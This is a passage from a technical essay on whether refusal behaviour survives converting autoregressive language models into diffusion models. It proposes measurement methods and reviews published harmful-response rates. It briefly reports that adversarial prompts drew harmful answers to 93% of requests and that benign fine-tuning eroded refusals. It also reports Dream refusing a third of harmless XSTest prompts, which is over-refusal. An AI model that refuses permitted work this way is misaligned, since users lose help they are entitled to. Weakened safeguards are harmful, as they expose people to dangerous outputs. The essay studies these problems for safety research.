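| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | about 1.3 billion tokens | no separate stage | possibly some from the Llama-Nemotron data, amount unknown |
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B A4B, final release | instruction-tuned | under 10% of the source's training tokens, over two stages | reinforcement learning, as the second of those stages | none specified for the conversion |

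### Refusals in a base source

Four of the six models in the table came from base checkpoints, but those checkpoints may still have refused some harmful requests, because developers sometimes include instruction data in pretraining. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes mixing high-quality instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2, as with earlier Qwen models, to help the models learn from examples and follow instructions. If Qwen2.5, the next generation, was pretrained the same way, Dream's source model was trained on assistant-style answers, some of which may have been refusals. This could help explain why a Qwen base checkpoint refused nearly all harmful requests in the test described earlier.

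Dream-Base is therefore useful for studying retention, even though its source is a base model. No instruction tuning separates Qwen2.5-7B from Dream-Base, so a researcher could give both models the same harmful requests and compare their responses. If Qwen refused many of the requests and Dream-Base answered them, the 580 billion tokens of conversion training would have weakened whatever tendency to refuse Qwen learned during pretraining.

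If Dream-Base refused harmful requests, it would be hard to tell whether those refusals had survived the conversion or been learned during it. Ye and colleagues trained Dream on Dolma, DCLM-Baseline and OpenCoder, which are large public collections of text and code. Web text can include copies of chatbot conversations that contain refusals. Refusals learned in pretraining may also be more or less durable than those from dedicated safety tuning, so a result for Dream-Base would not necessarily apply to a model like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

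### Instruction data that could teach refusal again

Dream-Instruct had a clearer chance to learn refusals. Its 1.8 million instruction pairs came from Tulu 3 and SmolLM 2, two open projects that published their tuning data. Tulu 3's data covers safety as well as mathematics, code and general instructions. Ye and colleagues do not say how many pairs came from each project or whether they kept the safety examples.

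Even a small share of refusals in the fine-tuning data could have taught Dream-Instruct to refuse. If 1% of the pairs were refusals, it would have trained on 18,000 of them, three times each. Its refusals are therefore weak evidence that anything survived from Qwen2.5. Since Dream-Base is public, a researcher could measure how much refusal the tuning taught by fine-tuning it on the same data with and without the safety examples and comparing the two models.

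Both of LLaDA2.0's tuning stages offered the same opportunity. The contents of SDAR's instruction data are less clear. Cheng and colleagues call the data high quality, but their account of the training set-up gives its size without describing what it contains.

As a control for SDAR, Cheng and colleagues trained ordinary autoregressive models from the same Qwen3 checkpoints, on the same 50 billion tokens and the same instruction data. If that data contains refusals, comparing the two versions would show whether a diffusion model learns them as well as an autoregressive model does. The two versions scored similarly on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The diffusion version scored lower at 4 billion parameters (56.6 against 58.4) but higher at 8 billion (61.4 against 60.8) and 30 billion (60.6 against 57.7).

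Cheng and colleagues cite the result for the largest model to suggest that block diffusion may reinforce alignment better. Alignment here means doing what the user asks. The result does not show that SDAR refuses more often, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully might also be more likely to follow harmful ones.

Fast-dLLM v2 had no separate tuning stage because its conversion data was already instruction data. According to the online summary, this was the Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset, a public Nvidia collection that includes a safety category and much larger amounts of mathematics and code. Neither the summary nor the paper's abstract gives the share of safety examples in the conversion data. The source model already refused some requests, so the data may have reinforced that behavior while the conversion was changing it.

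Wu and colleagues also trained autoregressive controls, called Qwen2.5-Nemo-FT, on the same data as Fast-dLLM v2. Fast-dLLM v2 is one of the best available models for studying whether safety alignment survives conversion, because researchers can compare it with both the original Qwen2.5-Instruct and a version that was trained on the new data but stayed autoregressive.

### DiffusionGemma's two training stages

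Google DeepMind converted Gemma 4 in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to correct a block of noisy text, given the clean text before it.

Before this stage, Gemma 4 could not turn noise into text. After a moderate amount of training, it gave good results when answering directly. It needed much more training to reason in writing before answering, because early versions often repeated themselves or got stuck in loops. Refusals might also recover at different rates in the two modes. A developer who tested only direct answers could miss a failure that appears when the model reasons about a harmful request first.

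The second stage combined reinforcement learning with sampler distillation. The model first generated answers using many steps. Training then rewarded the good ones and taught the model to produce similar answers in fewer steps. This raised the average score on two benchmarks of science and coding by about 10 points. The number of tokens generated per pass through the network rose from 5 to nearly 20, and answers became about half as long.

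Google DeepMind says the second stage was meant to improve areas such as helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction following. Safety is not listed, but the list is not exhaustive. If Gemma 4's own reinforcement learning rewarded refusing harmful requests and the data adapted from it kept those rewards, the second stage taught refusal again. If the data kept only the helpfulness rewards, the second stage could have weakened refusals that had survived the first.

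The safety measures Google describes on the model card concern pretraining data. Google filtered out child sexual abuse material and some personal information, and removed other content for quality and safety reasons. Such filtering limits the harmful material a model can learn, but it does not supply examples of refusing. The model card's description of the filtering also does not show what was in the data for the two conversion stages.

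Google DeepMind could test the checkpoint between supervised training and reinforcement learning. If it already refused as often as Gemma 4, reinforcement learning could not explain the refusals. The supervised data could still have contained refusals, so Google DeepMind would also have to check that data before concluding that the refusals were retained from Gemma 4.

Anyone with the released weights can also test DiffusionGemma autoregressively, with the model writing one token at a time. Its scores in this mode mostly fall between its diffusion scores and those of Gemma 4. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, it scored 73.2 with diffusion and 79.8 autoregressively, compared with 82.3 for Gemma 4. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the scores were 69.1, 84.2 and 88.3, in the same order. The weights are the same in both modes, so most of the loss in mathematics comes from how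 the model generates its answers.

The same comparison would work for refusals. If DiffusionGemma refused a set of harmful requests when generating autoregressively but answered them when using diffusion, its weights would still support refusal, and a developer might fix the problem by changing how the model samples its answers. If it answered the requests in both modes, the training would probably have damaged the refusals, and changing the sampling would be less likely to help.

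### Classifying a converted model

To judge whether safety alignment survived a model's conversion, we need to know how often the source model refused harmful requests and whether the later training data contained refusals.

If the source refused reliably and the later data contained no refusals, the converted model is a test of retention, although unrelated training might still produce a few new refusals. If the source rarely refused and the later data contained refusals, it is a test of relearning. If the source refused and the later data also contained refusals, retention and relearning are mixed together. If neither contained refusals, the model can't help answer either question.

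Applied to the models above, this gives:

| Model | Best classification | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuLLaMA | neither | refusals Llama 2 may have learned in pretraining |
| Dream-Base | weak test of retention | how often Qwen2.5-7B refuses, and refusals in web text |
| Dream-Instruct | mainly relearning | how much of Tulu 3's safety data it used |
| SDAR 8B, instruction-tuned | mainly relearning, if its data has refusals | contents of the instruction data |
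| LLaDA2.0 | mainly relearning | how often the base models refused |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | mixture | share of safety examples in the conversion data |
| DiffusionGemma | mixture | contents of both training stages |

BYOD would be a test of retention if its instruction data contained no refusals.

These classifications are based on what we can learn from each model, and a measurement could change them. For example, if Qwen2.5-7B refused nearly all harmful requests before conversion, Dream-Instruct would be classified as a mixture.

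An autoregressive control helps to explain a change in refusals. Let $R_S$ be the refusal rate of the source model on harmful requests, $R_A$ the rate of an autoregressive model trained further on the conversion data, and $R_D$ the rate of the converted model. The total change splits into two parts:

$$R_D-R_S=(R_A-R_S)+(R_D-R_A)$$

The difference in refusals between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Nemo-FT is the effect of the additional data, and the difference between Qwen2.5-Nemo-FT and Fast-dLLM v2 is the effect of switching to diffusion. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 95% of a set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-Nemo-FT 85% and Fast-dLLM v2 80%. The data would then account for 10 percentage points of the 15-point drop, and diffusion for the other 5.

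Even with this control, the researcher still couldn't distinguish retention from relearning. If all three models refused 95% of the requests, the source's refusals might have survived, or the model might have relearned to refuse from safety examples in the data. To find out, the researcher would have to remove those examples and convert the source again. If the new model still refused 90% of the requests, most of the behavior would have been retained, but if it refused only 20%, the high rate in the original conversion would have depended on the safety examples.

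### Source type and training length

The existing models are poor evidence on whether longer conversions destroy more safety behavior, because the conversions with the largest known token counts all began from base checkpoints. Dream's conversion used 580 billion tokens, DiffuLLaMA's 65 billion and SDAR's 50 billion. Fast-dLLM v2 7B, which began from an instruction-tuned model, used about 1.3 billion, and BYOD used at most 0.1 billion.

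The models with long conversions came from source models that probably refused less to begin with. If refusals fell as conversion length rose across all five models, long training might have erased them, but the same pattern could appear even if conversion length had no effect.

The three long conversions used pretraining text and code, while Fast-dLLM v2 and BYOD used instruction data, which is more likely to contain refusals. A model with a short conversion might therefore refuse more often because its source model was safer, because the conversion changed it less, or because its conversion data contained more refusals.

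The design of the diffusion process adds a further complication. Dream and DiffuLLaMA fill in the whole text, while SDAR and Fast-dLLM v2 work in blocks. Hou and Kwok (2026), in *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*, calculate how often random masking gives a model the same visible words that an autoregressive model would have. For a block of $B$ tokens, the probability that exactly the first $k$ are visible and the rest are masked is

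$$\frac{1}{(B+1)\binom{B}{k}}$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{B}{k}$ counts the ways to choose $k$ visible tokens out of $B$. The source model predicts the first word of a refusal with none of the answer visible, which corresponds to $k=0$ when the refusal starts at the beginning of a block. This case occurs in 1 of 33 training examples (about 3%) with blocks of 32 tokens, but in only 1 of 1,025 (about 0.1%) when a 1,024-token answer is treated as one block. Block diffusion therefore trains the model more often to start an answer as its source did, which could help preserve its tendency to open with a refusal.

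Hou and Kwok also found signs that block diffusion models keep more of an autoregressive model's behavior. On HumanEval, strict left-to-right generation gave SDAR its best score, 1.9 points above the best of three more flexible methods. The same method gave LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues trained from scratch, its worst score, 4.2 points below two of the flexible methods. But SDAR and LLaDA differ in their starting weights and their use of blocks, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

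They also argue that short conversions leave much of the source's left-to-right behavior intact, since Qwen2.5 7B trained on 18 trillion tokens and Fast-dLLM v2 added only 1 billion. This argument is plausible for general language ability but weaker for refusals, which may depend mostly on the much smaller instruction-tuning stage. If the 1 million pairs in Qwen's supervised fine-tuning averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 1 billion tokens, roughly as many as the conversion used.

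DiffusionGemma may be the exception to the pattern, with an instruction-tuned source and a long conversion. Google DeepMind says only that the conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as the source's training. If the source was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the conversion could have used up to 1 trillion, more than Dream's, but the true figure could be far lower. Google DeepMind also describes the supervised stage as comparatively short because of limited computing power.

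A researcher could separate the effects of source type and training length by converting both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same recipe, using data without refusals, and testing each at several points during training. A gradual loss of refusals in the instruction-tuned version would show the effect of length, and the base version would show how much refusal comes from pretraining alone. The first billion tokens would take fairly little computation, 8 to 12 hours on 64 A100 GPUs according to the summary of *Fast-dLLM v2*. Extending both runs to 50 billion tokens, the length of SDAR's conversion, would take about 38 times as much.

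## How to measure safety before and after conversion

A model's refusal rate depends partly on the prompts, the generation settings and the judge (the person or program that scores the answers). To measure the effect of conversion, a researcher has to keep these the same for the source and converted models, then compare their answers prompt by prompt.

### Running both models under the same conditions

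The original and converted models should receive the same prompts in the same chat format, with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request). *XSTest* (2023), a test of over-refusal, found that system prompts change how models handle risky requests, but not consistently. A converted model with a new system prompt might therefore refuse more or less often because of the prompt rather than the conversion.

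Answer length also affects safety measurements. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that changing the number of generated tokens could shift harmful-response rates by up to 30% when the judge matched phrases, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Such a limit only cuts off an autoregressive model's answer, but a diffusion model that fills in the whole answer at once also receives that many masks as input, so the limit can change even the first word. BYOD's training examples had at most 256 tokens, so a 512-token test would mix the effects of conversion and unfamiliar length. Testing the original and converted models at each length would show how much length affects the results.

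The converted model also has sampler settings that the source model lacks, so a researcher should record the block size, the number of steps, the rule for choosing which tokens to keep, the temperature (which controls randomness) and any rule for stopping early. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) report generating 128-token answers in blocks of 32 tokens with 128 steps, using two judges and running every experiment three times. They also tested DiffuGuard, an existing defense that changes how the sampler remasks tokens but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Under the same attacks, it lowered LLaDA's average harmful-response rate on one benchmark from 41.4% to 33.5% but raised Dream's from 18.5% to 42.2%.

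Early stopping can make a failure look like an easy answer. DiffusionGemma's recommended sampler allows up to 48 steps for each block of 256 tokens, but stops sooner if the predictions have high confidence and have stopped changing. Google DeepMind found that an earlier checkpoint often repeated the same words under this sampler. The model predicted the repeated words with high confidence, so the sampler stopped early.

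### Scoring four outcomes separately

Researchers should count harmful answers, refusals, over-refusals and broken text separately. A model can respond coherently to a harmful prompt without refusing or helping, for example by changing the subject. For this reason, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses a judge called WildGuard to label refusal and harm separately.

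A combined score can make very different models look the same. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) computes one error rate for XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Errors are full or partial refusals of harmless prompts and full compliance with harmful ones. A model whose only errors are refusing 45 harmless prompts scores 10%, and so does one whose only errors are fully complying with 45 harmful prompts. If conversion turned the first model into the second, the score would not change.

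### Choosing the prompts

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 313 harmful requests in six categories, with at least 50 in each. They chose requests that major developers' models refused and that had factually verifiable answers. A language model judges whether each answer refuses, then rates how specific and convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

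$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise. A non-refusing answer rated 4 and 3 has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, so it scores 0.625. The score measures how useful the answer would be to someone with a harmful aim, which depends on the model's ability as well as its willingness to help.

HarmBench mostly measures willingness. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the user asked, even if it failed. A program for secretly recording someone's typing would count even if it had a bug. If a model's HarmBench rate stayed the same after conversion while its StrongREJECT score fell, the model would probably have become less capable rather than safer.

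HarmBench has 400 text requests, 100 of which are for copyrighted material. An answer to one of these counts as harmful only if it contains the copyrighted text, so a converted model that can no longer reproduce a song's lyrics would appear safer. It makes sense to report these requests separately, especially for a conversion like DiffuLLaMA that lost much of the source model's knowledge.

Detecting over-refusal requires harmless prompts. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) paired each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a fake charity's business model with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. They acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline. XSTest's harmless prompts, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon, are worded like harmful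 ones.

Researchers often use these benchmarks with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For a first test of conversion, the unmodified requests are better. An attack designed for autoregressive models might fail on a diffusion model because the two kinds of model generate text differently, which would make the converted model look safer than it is.

### How judges make mistakes

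The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, checks the first 20 characters of an answer for a dozen phrases such as "I cannot". This can work well when a model always refuses in the same way. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Token Positions* that 97% of LLaDA's safe answers to StrongREJECT followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that".

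A converted model might word its refusals differently, particularly if it was trained on new instruction data. *Refuse without Refusal* trained models on explanations of why a request is harmful, with the usual apology removed. When asked how to blow up a house, one of these models replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help, a refusal that a keyword judge would have missed.

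The opposite error is counting an answer as safe when it opens with an apology but then gives the harmful information. Conversion might make such answers more common, because a diffusion sampler can generate the beginning and middle of an answer at different times. Mazeika and colleagues recommend testing a judge on these answers before using it, along with random harmless paragraphs and answers to unrelated harmful requests.

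Language models are usually better judges than keyword searches. Chao and colleagues compared six judges' verdicts on 300 answers with the majority vote of three experts. A third of the answers came from XSTest, to test whether harmless material that resembled harmful material would mislead the judges.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers marked harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
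| Keyword search | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Even the best of these judges could distort a comparison. Let $r$ be the true harmful-response rate, $f$ the share of harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful, and $m$ the share of harmful answers that it misses. The measured rate is

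$$r_{\text{measured}}=r(1-m)+(1-r)f$$

A judge with the error rates of Llama 3 70B would measure a true rate of 8% as 18.2% and a true rate of 13% as 22.4%, shrinking the 5-point difference to about 4 points. Ordinary refusals are probably easier to judge than the answers in this test, so the distortion would usually be smaller.

Judge errors are more serious when they differ between the two models. Suppose both models actually give harmful answers 8% of the time, but the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags is 5 percentage points higher for the converted model. The converted model would then appear to give harmful answers 4.6 percentage points more often, even though conversion had not changed its safety.

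*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy varies with the model that wrote the answer, as well as with the attack and the topic. In tests against human labels, four existing judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The tests used only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the clear refusals, and many of the answers came from attacks, so the four judges would probably do better on plain requests. The study also could not measure how many harmful answers the judge that selected the answers had missed.

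Souly et al. and *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on answers from autoregressive models, so neither shows how well judges handle the errors typical of diffusion models.

### Checking for broken text

Incoherent text can make a converted model look either safer or less safe than it is. StrongREJECT gives incoherent answers a score of 0, the same as refusals, so a model that lost its ability to write during conversion would appear perfectly safe. A keyword judge would count the same answers as harmful, unless they happened to contain a phrase it treats as a refusal, such as "cannot".

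A simple program could detect some broken text, such as the endless repetition of a common word that DiffusionGemma occasionally produces. Perplexity under a separate language model can help find less obvious cases, but it can also flag unusual answers that are coherent, so people should check the flagged answers.

People should also label a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include answers the judge marked as safe, so that it can reveal harmful answers the judge missed. *Refuse without Refusal* used human labels to check a judge for partial refusals and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

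Harmless prompts provide a baseline rate of broken text. If a converted model writes broken text in response to 10% of both harmful and harmless prompts, conversion has probably damaged its writing in general. If it does so for 10% of harmful prompts but only 1% of harmless ones, it may be failing specifically when it would previously have refused.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives 400 harmful prompts to a source model and its converted version. These numbers are invented.

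| | Converted model refuses | Converted model does not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model refuses | 340 | 28 | 368 |
| Source model does not refuse | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

The refusal rate falls from 92% to 88%. The converted model no longer refuses 28 of the 368 prompts that the source model refused, or 7.6%. It also refuses 12 prompts that the source model did not, which partly offsets this loss in the overall rate. These new refusals could come from refusals in the conversion data or from random variation.

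To test whether the fall is more than chance, the researcher needs to account for the two models having answered the same prompts. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test for deciding whether a compressed model has become less accurate, and the same method works for refusals. It uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If conversion had not changed the overall tendency to refuse, each of these 40 prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. Writing $b$ for the lost refusals and $c$ for the new ones, the test statistic is

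$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(28-12)^2}{28+12}=6.4$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The value here is 6.4, which means a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the refusal rate is about 1 to 7 percentage points.

If the researcher wrongly treated the two sets of answers as independent, the same results would give a probability of about 6% and not appear significant. Pairing helps because most prompts get the same response from both models, so comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of the variation in how easy prompts are to refuse.

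McNemar's test detects only a net change. If the converted model had lost 28 refusals and gained 28, the statistic would be zero, even though the model now answered 28 requests that the source model had refused. A study of retention should therefore report the share of the source model's refusals that were lost as well as the test result.

Some of those losses would occur without conversion. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, sometimes with different software or hardware, and found that 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers switched between correct and incorrect. If refusals switched at the same rate, the model would change whether it refused 5 to 11 of the 400 prompts. The researcher can measure this variation directly by running the source model twice and counting the refusals lost between runs.

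A diffusion model's responses may vary more between runs because many samplers choose tokens at random. Running each prompt several times gives a better estimate of how often the model refuses it. But three runs of 400 prompts are not 1,200 independent prompts, so researchers should combine the results for each prompt before comparing the models.

The researcher should also read the 28 answers that replaced refusals. If 20 are harmful, conversion has made the model substantially less safe. If 20 are broken text, conversion has mainly damaged the model's writing, and further training to improve fluency might lead it either to refuse again or to give harmful answers.

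### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the harmful-response rate rises from 8% to 13%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If each model receives a separate random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.08(0.92)+0.13(0.87)]}{(0.13-0.08)^2}\approx 586$$

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary from prompt to prompt. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 589, so the researcher needs about 590 prompts per model. With only the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, the chance of detecting the change would be about 21%.

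Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number required. Kübler and colleagues derive a formula for the power of a paired test, meaning its chance of detecting a real change. Let $p$ be the share of prompts on which the models' results differ and $\delta$ the change in the overall rate. Rearranging their formula for the same significance level and power gives

$$N=\frac{p\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

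If the results differ on 10% of prompts, as in the invented example, detecting a 5-point change requires about 314 prompts, almost exactly the size of StrongREJECT. If they differ on 19%, the paired test needs about 600 prompts and offers no advantage over an unpaired one. A researcher can estimate this share beforehand with a small pilot test.

StrongREJECT, HarmBench and JailbreakBench together have 813 harmful text prompts, which would be enough in either case. Removing duplicates would reduce the total somewhat, since JailbreakBench took some of its requests from earlier collections, including HarmBench. Results for each category would still be imprecise, because a category may have only about 50 prompts.

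Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computation by removing examples on which a model's result rarely changes. This makes sense for tests of mathematics or knowledge, but it could be a mistake for safety tests, because the prompts that a source model always refuses may include the most dangerous ones. If conversion badly damaged refusals, the converted model could start answering those prompts.

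### Isolating the effect of the diffusion objective

Researchers need the autoregressive control described earlier to separate the effect of the new data from that of the diffusion objective. The effect of the data is the difference between the source model's refusal rate $R_S$ and the control's rate $R_A$, and the effect of the objective is the difference between $R_A$ and the converted model's rate $R_D$.

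The control should train on the same examples as the converted model, in the same order and for the same number of updates. If the conversion trains only adapters, the control should too. Even then, next-token prediction trains the control on every answer token, while masked diffusion trains the converted model on about half of them on average. Complementary masking, which Bie and colleagues used for LLaDA2.0, would remove this difference.

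The learning rate is harder to match because the best rate for diffusion may not be the best for next-token prediction. If $R_D$ is lower than $R_A$ at one shared rate, the researcher should repeat the comparison at a few others before attributing the difference to the objective. The difference also includes the effects of everything else that changes in the switch to diffusion, such as bidirectional attention and the sampler.

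If the training data contains refusals, a diffusion model may learn them more slowly because the masks can miss important words such as "cannot". A lower $R_D$ could then mean either that diffusion damaged the old refusals or that it taught new ones less well. Training both models on data without refusals would remove this ambiguity.

Matched comparisons, in which the models differ in only one way, make it easier to tell what caused a change in safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared two versions of an OpenAI model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in architecture, data and overall ability as well as safety training. The two comparisons gave similar results, but only the first could isolate the effect of safety training. Comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Dream-Instruct has the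 same weakness as the second comparison, because these models differ in more than conversion.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the control needed here, although it doesn't involve diffusion. It studies models that pass their internal states through the same layers several times. Two versions were trained with the same data, schedule and other settings, but different losses. The researchers trained each version with three random seeds, and the loss affected refusals more than the seed did. With only one pass through the layers, one version achieved its safety by refusing harmless prompts as well, which a test using only harmful prompts would have missed.

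Anyone with the weights of Qwen2.5-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Nemo-FT and Fast-dLLM v2 could make this comparison for diffusion conversion without further training. SDAR's controls started from base models, so testing them would show more about how well each objective teaches refusal than about whether it preserves existing safety tuning.

### Testing DiffusionGemma in both modes

Another test is to compare refusals between DiffusionGemma's two generation modes. Both modes process the prompt with the same weights and causal attention, so the model's internal representation of a harmful request is the same. Any systematic difference in refusals must therefore come from how the model generates the answer.

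The researcher would give the same prompts to Gemma 4 and to DiffusionGemma in both its autoregressive and diffusion modes. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma's autoregressive mode generate text the same way but have different weights, so comparing their refusals shows the effect of conversion training.

This test cannot replace the autoregressive control. The conversion trained Gemma 4 on new data and with a new objective at the same time, and switching the generation mode afterwards cannot separate their effects on the weights. The converted model could also produce broken text in autoregressive mode, because the conversion mainly trained it to fill in blocks, and this would complicate the results.

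Answer length needs care when the model reasons before answering. Google DeepMind found that answers with reasoning, across seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and code, averaged 4,001 tokens with diffusion, 5,184 in autoregressive mode and 7,207 for Gemma 4. A 512-token limit would cut off many of these before the final answer. The researcher could run the first test with reasoning off, then repeat it with reasoning on and a limit high enough for all three to finish.

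If DiffusionGemma refuses less often with diffusion, the researcher could increase the number of steps. Early stopping would have to be off, or the model might not use the extra steps. Google DeepMind describes generation with 192 steps per block as close to writing one token at a time in any order. If refusals returned as the number of steps rose, the likely cause of the drop would be predicting too many tokens at once. If refusals stayed low at 192 steps, the cause would more likely be the order in which the model writes tokens or the bidirectional attention within each block.

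## What the published measurements show

*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2, which Wu and colleagues converted from it, on the same harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The paper mainly studies the effect of switching off neurons involved in refusal, but it also reports results for the unmodified models, along with Dream-Instruct and LLaDA. Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. The paper also scores each model on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

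| Model | Origin | Harmful-response rate | Harmful answers out of 313 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | autoregressive source model | 8.0% | 25 | 78.5% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | conversion of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.0% | 22 | 78.4% |
| Dream-Instruct 7B | conversion, almost certainly of the Qwen2.5-7B base model | 1.9% | 6 | 51.8% |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | diffusion model trained from random weights | 2.6% | 8 | 73.2% |

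The paper gives percentages, and the counts in the table assume that each model answered all 313 StrongREJECT requests once. That assumption is almost certainly right, because all 14 harmful-response rates from the experiment, including those for models with neurons switched off, match a whole number of answers out of 313 to one decimal place. Fewer than a third of such percentages would match by chance, so the probability of all 14 doing so is about one in ten million. The rates can't all be based on 100 StrongREJECT requests, the number used in a later experiment in the same paper, because 100 requests could produce only whole percentages.

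Fast-dLLM v2 gave three fewer harmful answers than its source model, a drop of about 1 percentage point. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change is

$$(0.0703-0.0799)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0799(0.9201)+0.0703(0.9297)}{313}}\approx -0.010\pm 0.041$$

The true change could therefore be between about 3 points worse and 5 points better, which makes a large loss of safety unlikely. If the conversion had erased half of Qwen's refusals, Fast-dLLM v2 would probably have given well over 100 harmful answers instead of 22. The result is still no reason to think that Fast-dLLM v2 is safer than Qwen.

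A paired interval would be better, since both models answered the same requests, but the totals do not show which requests drew harmful answers. If all 22 requests that Fast-dLLM v2 answered harmfully were among Qwen's 25, the interval would run from 2.0 percentage points better than Qwen to 0.1 points worse. With no requests in common, it would run from 5.3 points better to 3.3 points worse. With 11 in common, the models would differ on 25 requests, or 8%, and the interval would run from 4.1 points better to 2.2 points worse. At that rate of disagreement, a researcher would need about 6,300 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point.

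The totals limit how much safety the conversion can have lost. Llama Guard 3 classified Qwen's responses to 288 requests as safe and 22 of Fast-dLLM v2's responses as harmful. Even if all 22 were to those 288 requests, Fast-dLLM v2's responses to the other 266, or 92%, would still be classified as safe.

Llama Guard 3 would probably also rate evasive or broken text as safe, so a safe response is not necessarily a refusal. General damage to the model's writing is unlikely to explain the safe ratings, since Fast-dLLM v2 matched its source model on GSM8K, where garbled answers would usually be wrong. But neither StrongREJECT nor GSM8K measures over-refusal, so these results would not show whether Fast-dLLM v2 had become more cautious with harmless requests.

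Judge errors also matter when so few answers are harmful. If Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 3% of safe responses, about nine of the answers it counted as harmful for each model would actually be safe. One person could read all 47 flagged answers from the two models in an afternoon to check for such mistakes.

The result also does not show whether Fast-dLLM v2 retained Qwen's refusals or relearned them, because its conversion data may have included safety examples. An experiment on other diffusion models suggests that such examples could make a large difference. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (*A2D*, 2025) fine-tuned Dream and LLaDA to give helpful answers, using only the safe part of a 30,000-example dataset. On plain harmful requests, Dream's harmful-response rate rose from 0.2% to 31.5% and LLaDA's from 14.6% to 44.0%.

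Fast-dLLM v2 was trained on far more than that, about 1.3 billion tokens, and lost little or nothing. Either Qwen's refusals are more durable than those of Dream and LLaDA, or the conversion data contained enough refusals to maintain them. Dumitrescu and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-Nemo-FT, the autoregressive control, so their results do not show the effect of the new data alone.

A model that refuses plain requests can still comply with adversarial ones. Dumitrescu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2 adversarial versions of 100 StrongREJECT requests, and each model gave harmful answers to 93% of them.

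### Dream's low rate and its over-refusal

Dream-Instruct gave 19 fewer harmful answers than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same calculation puts its rate of harmful answers between 2.7 and 9.4 percentage points lower, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Dream was almost certainly converted from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and then given its own instruction tuning, possibly with Tulu 3's safety examples. Dumitrescu and colleagues instead treat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the source, which would mean that conversion made the model safer. LLaDA, which was trained from random weights and so had no earlier refusals to keep, gave only two more harmful answers than Dream. Instruction tuning alone could therefore explain Dream's low rate of harmful answers, so that rate is not evidence that safety alignment survived the conversion.

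Dream also refuses many harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues tested it on XSTest, before adding their defense, it refused 32.9% of the harmless prompts, or about 82 of 250. LLaDA refused 11.5%, and LLaDA-1.5, a version with further preference training, refused 12.0%.

Dream even refused questions that do not resemble harmful requests. It refused 18.3% of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, while each version of LLaDA refused 2.5%.

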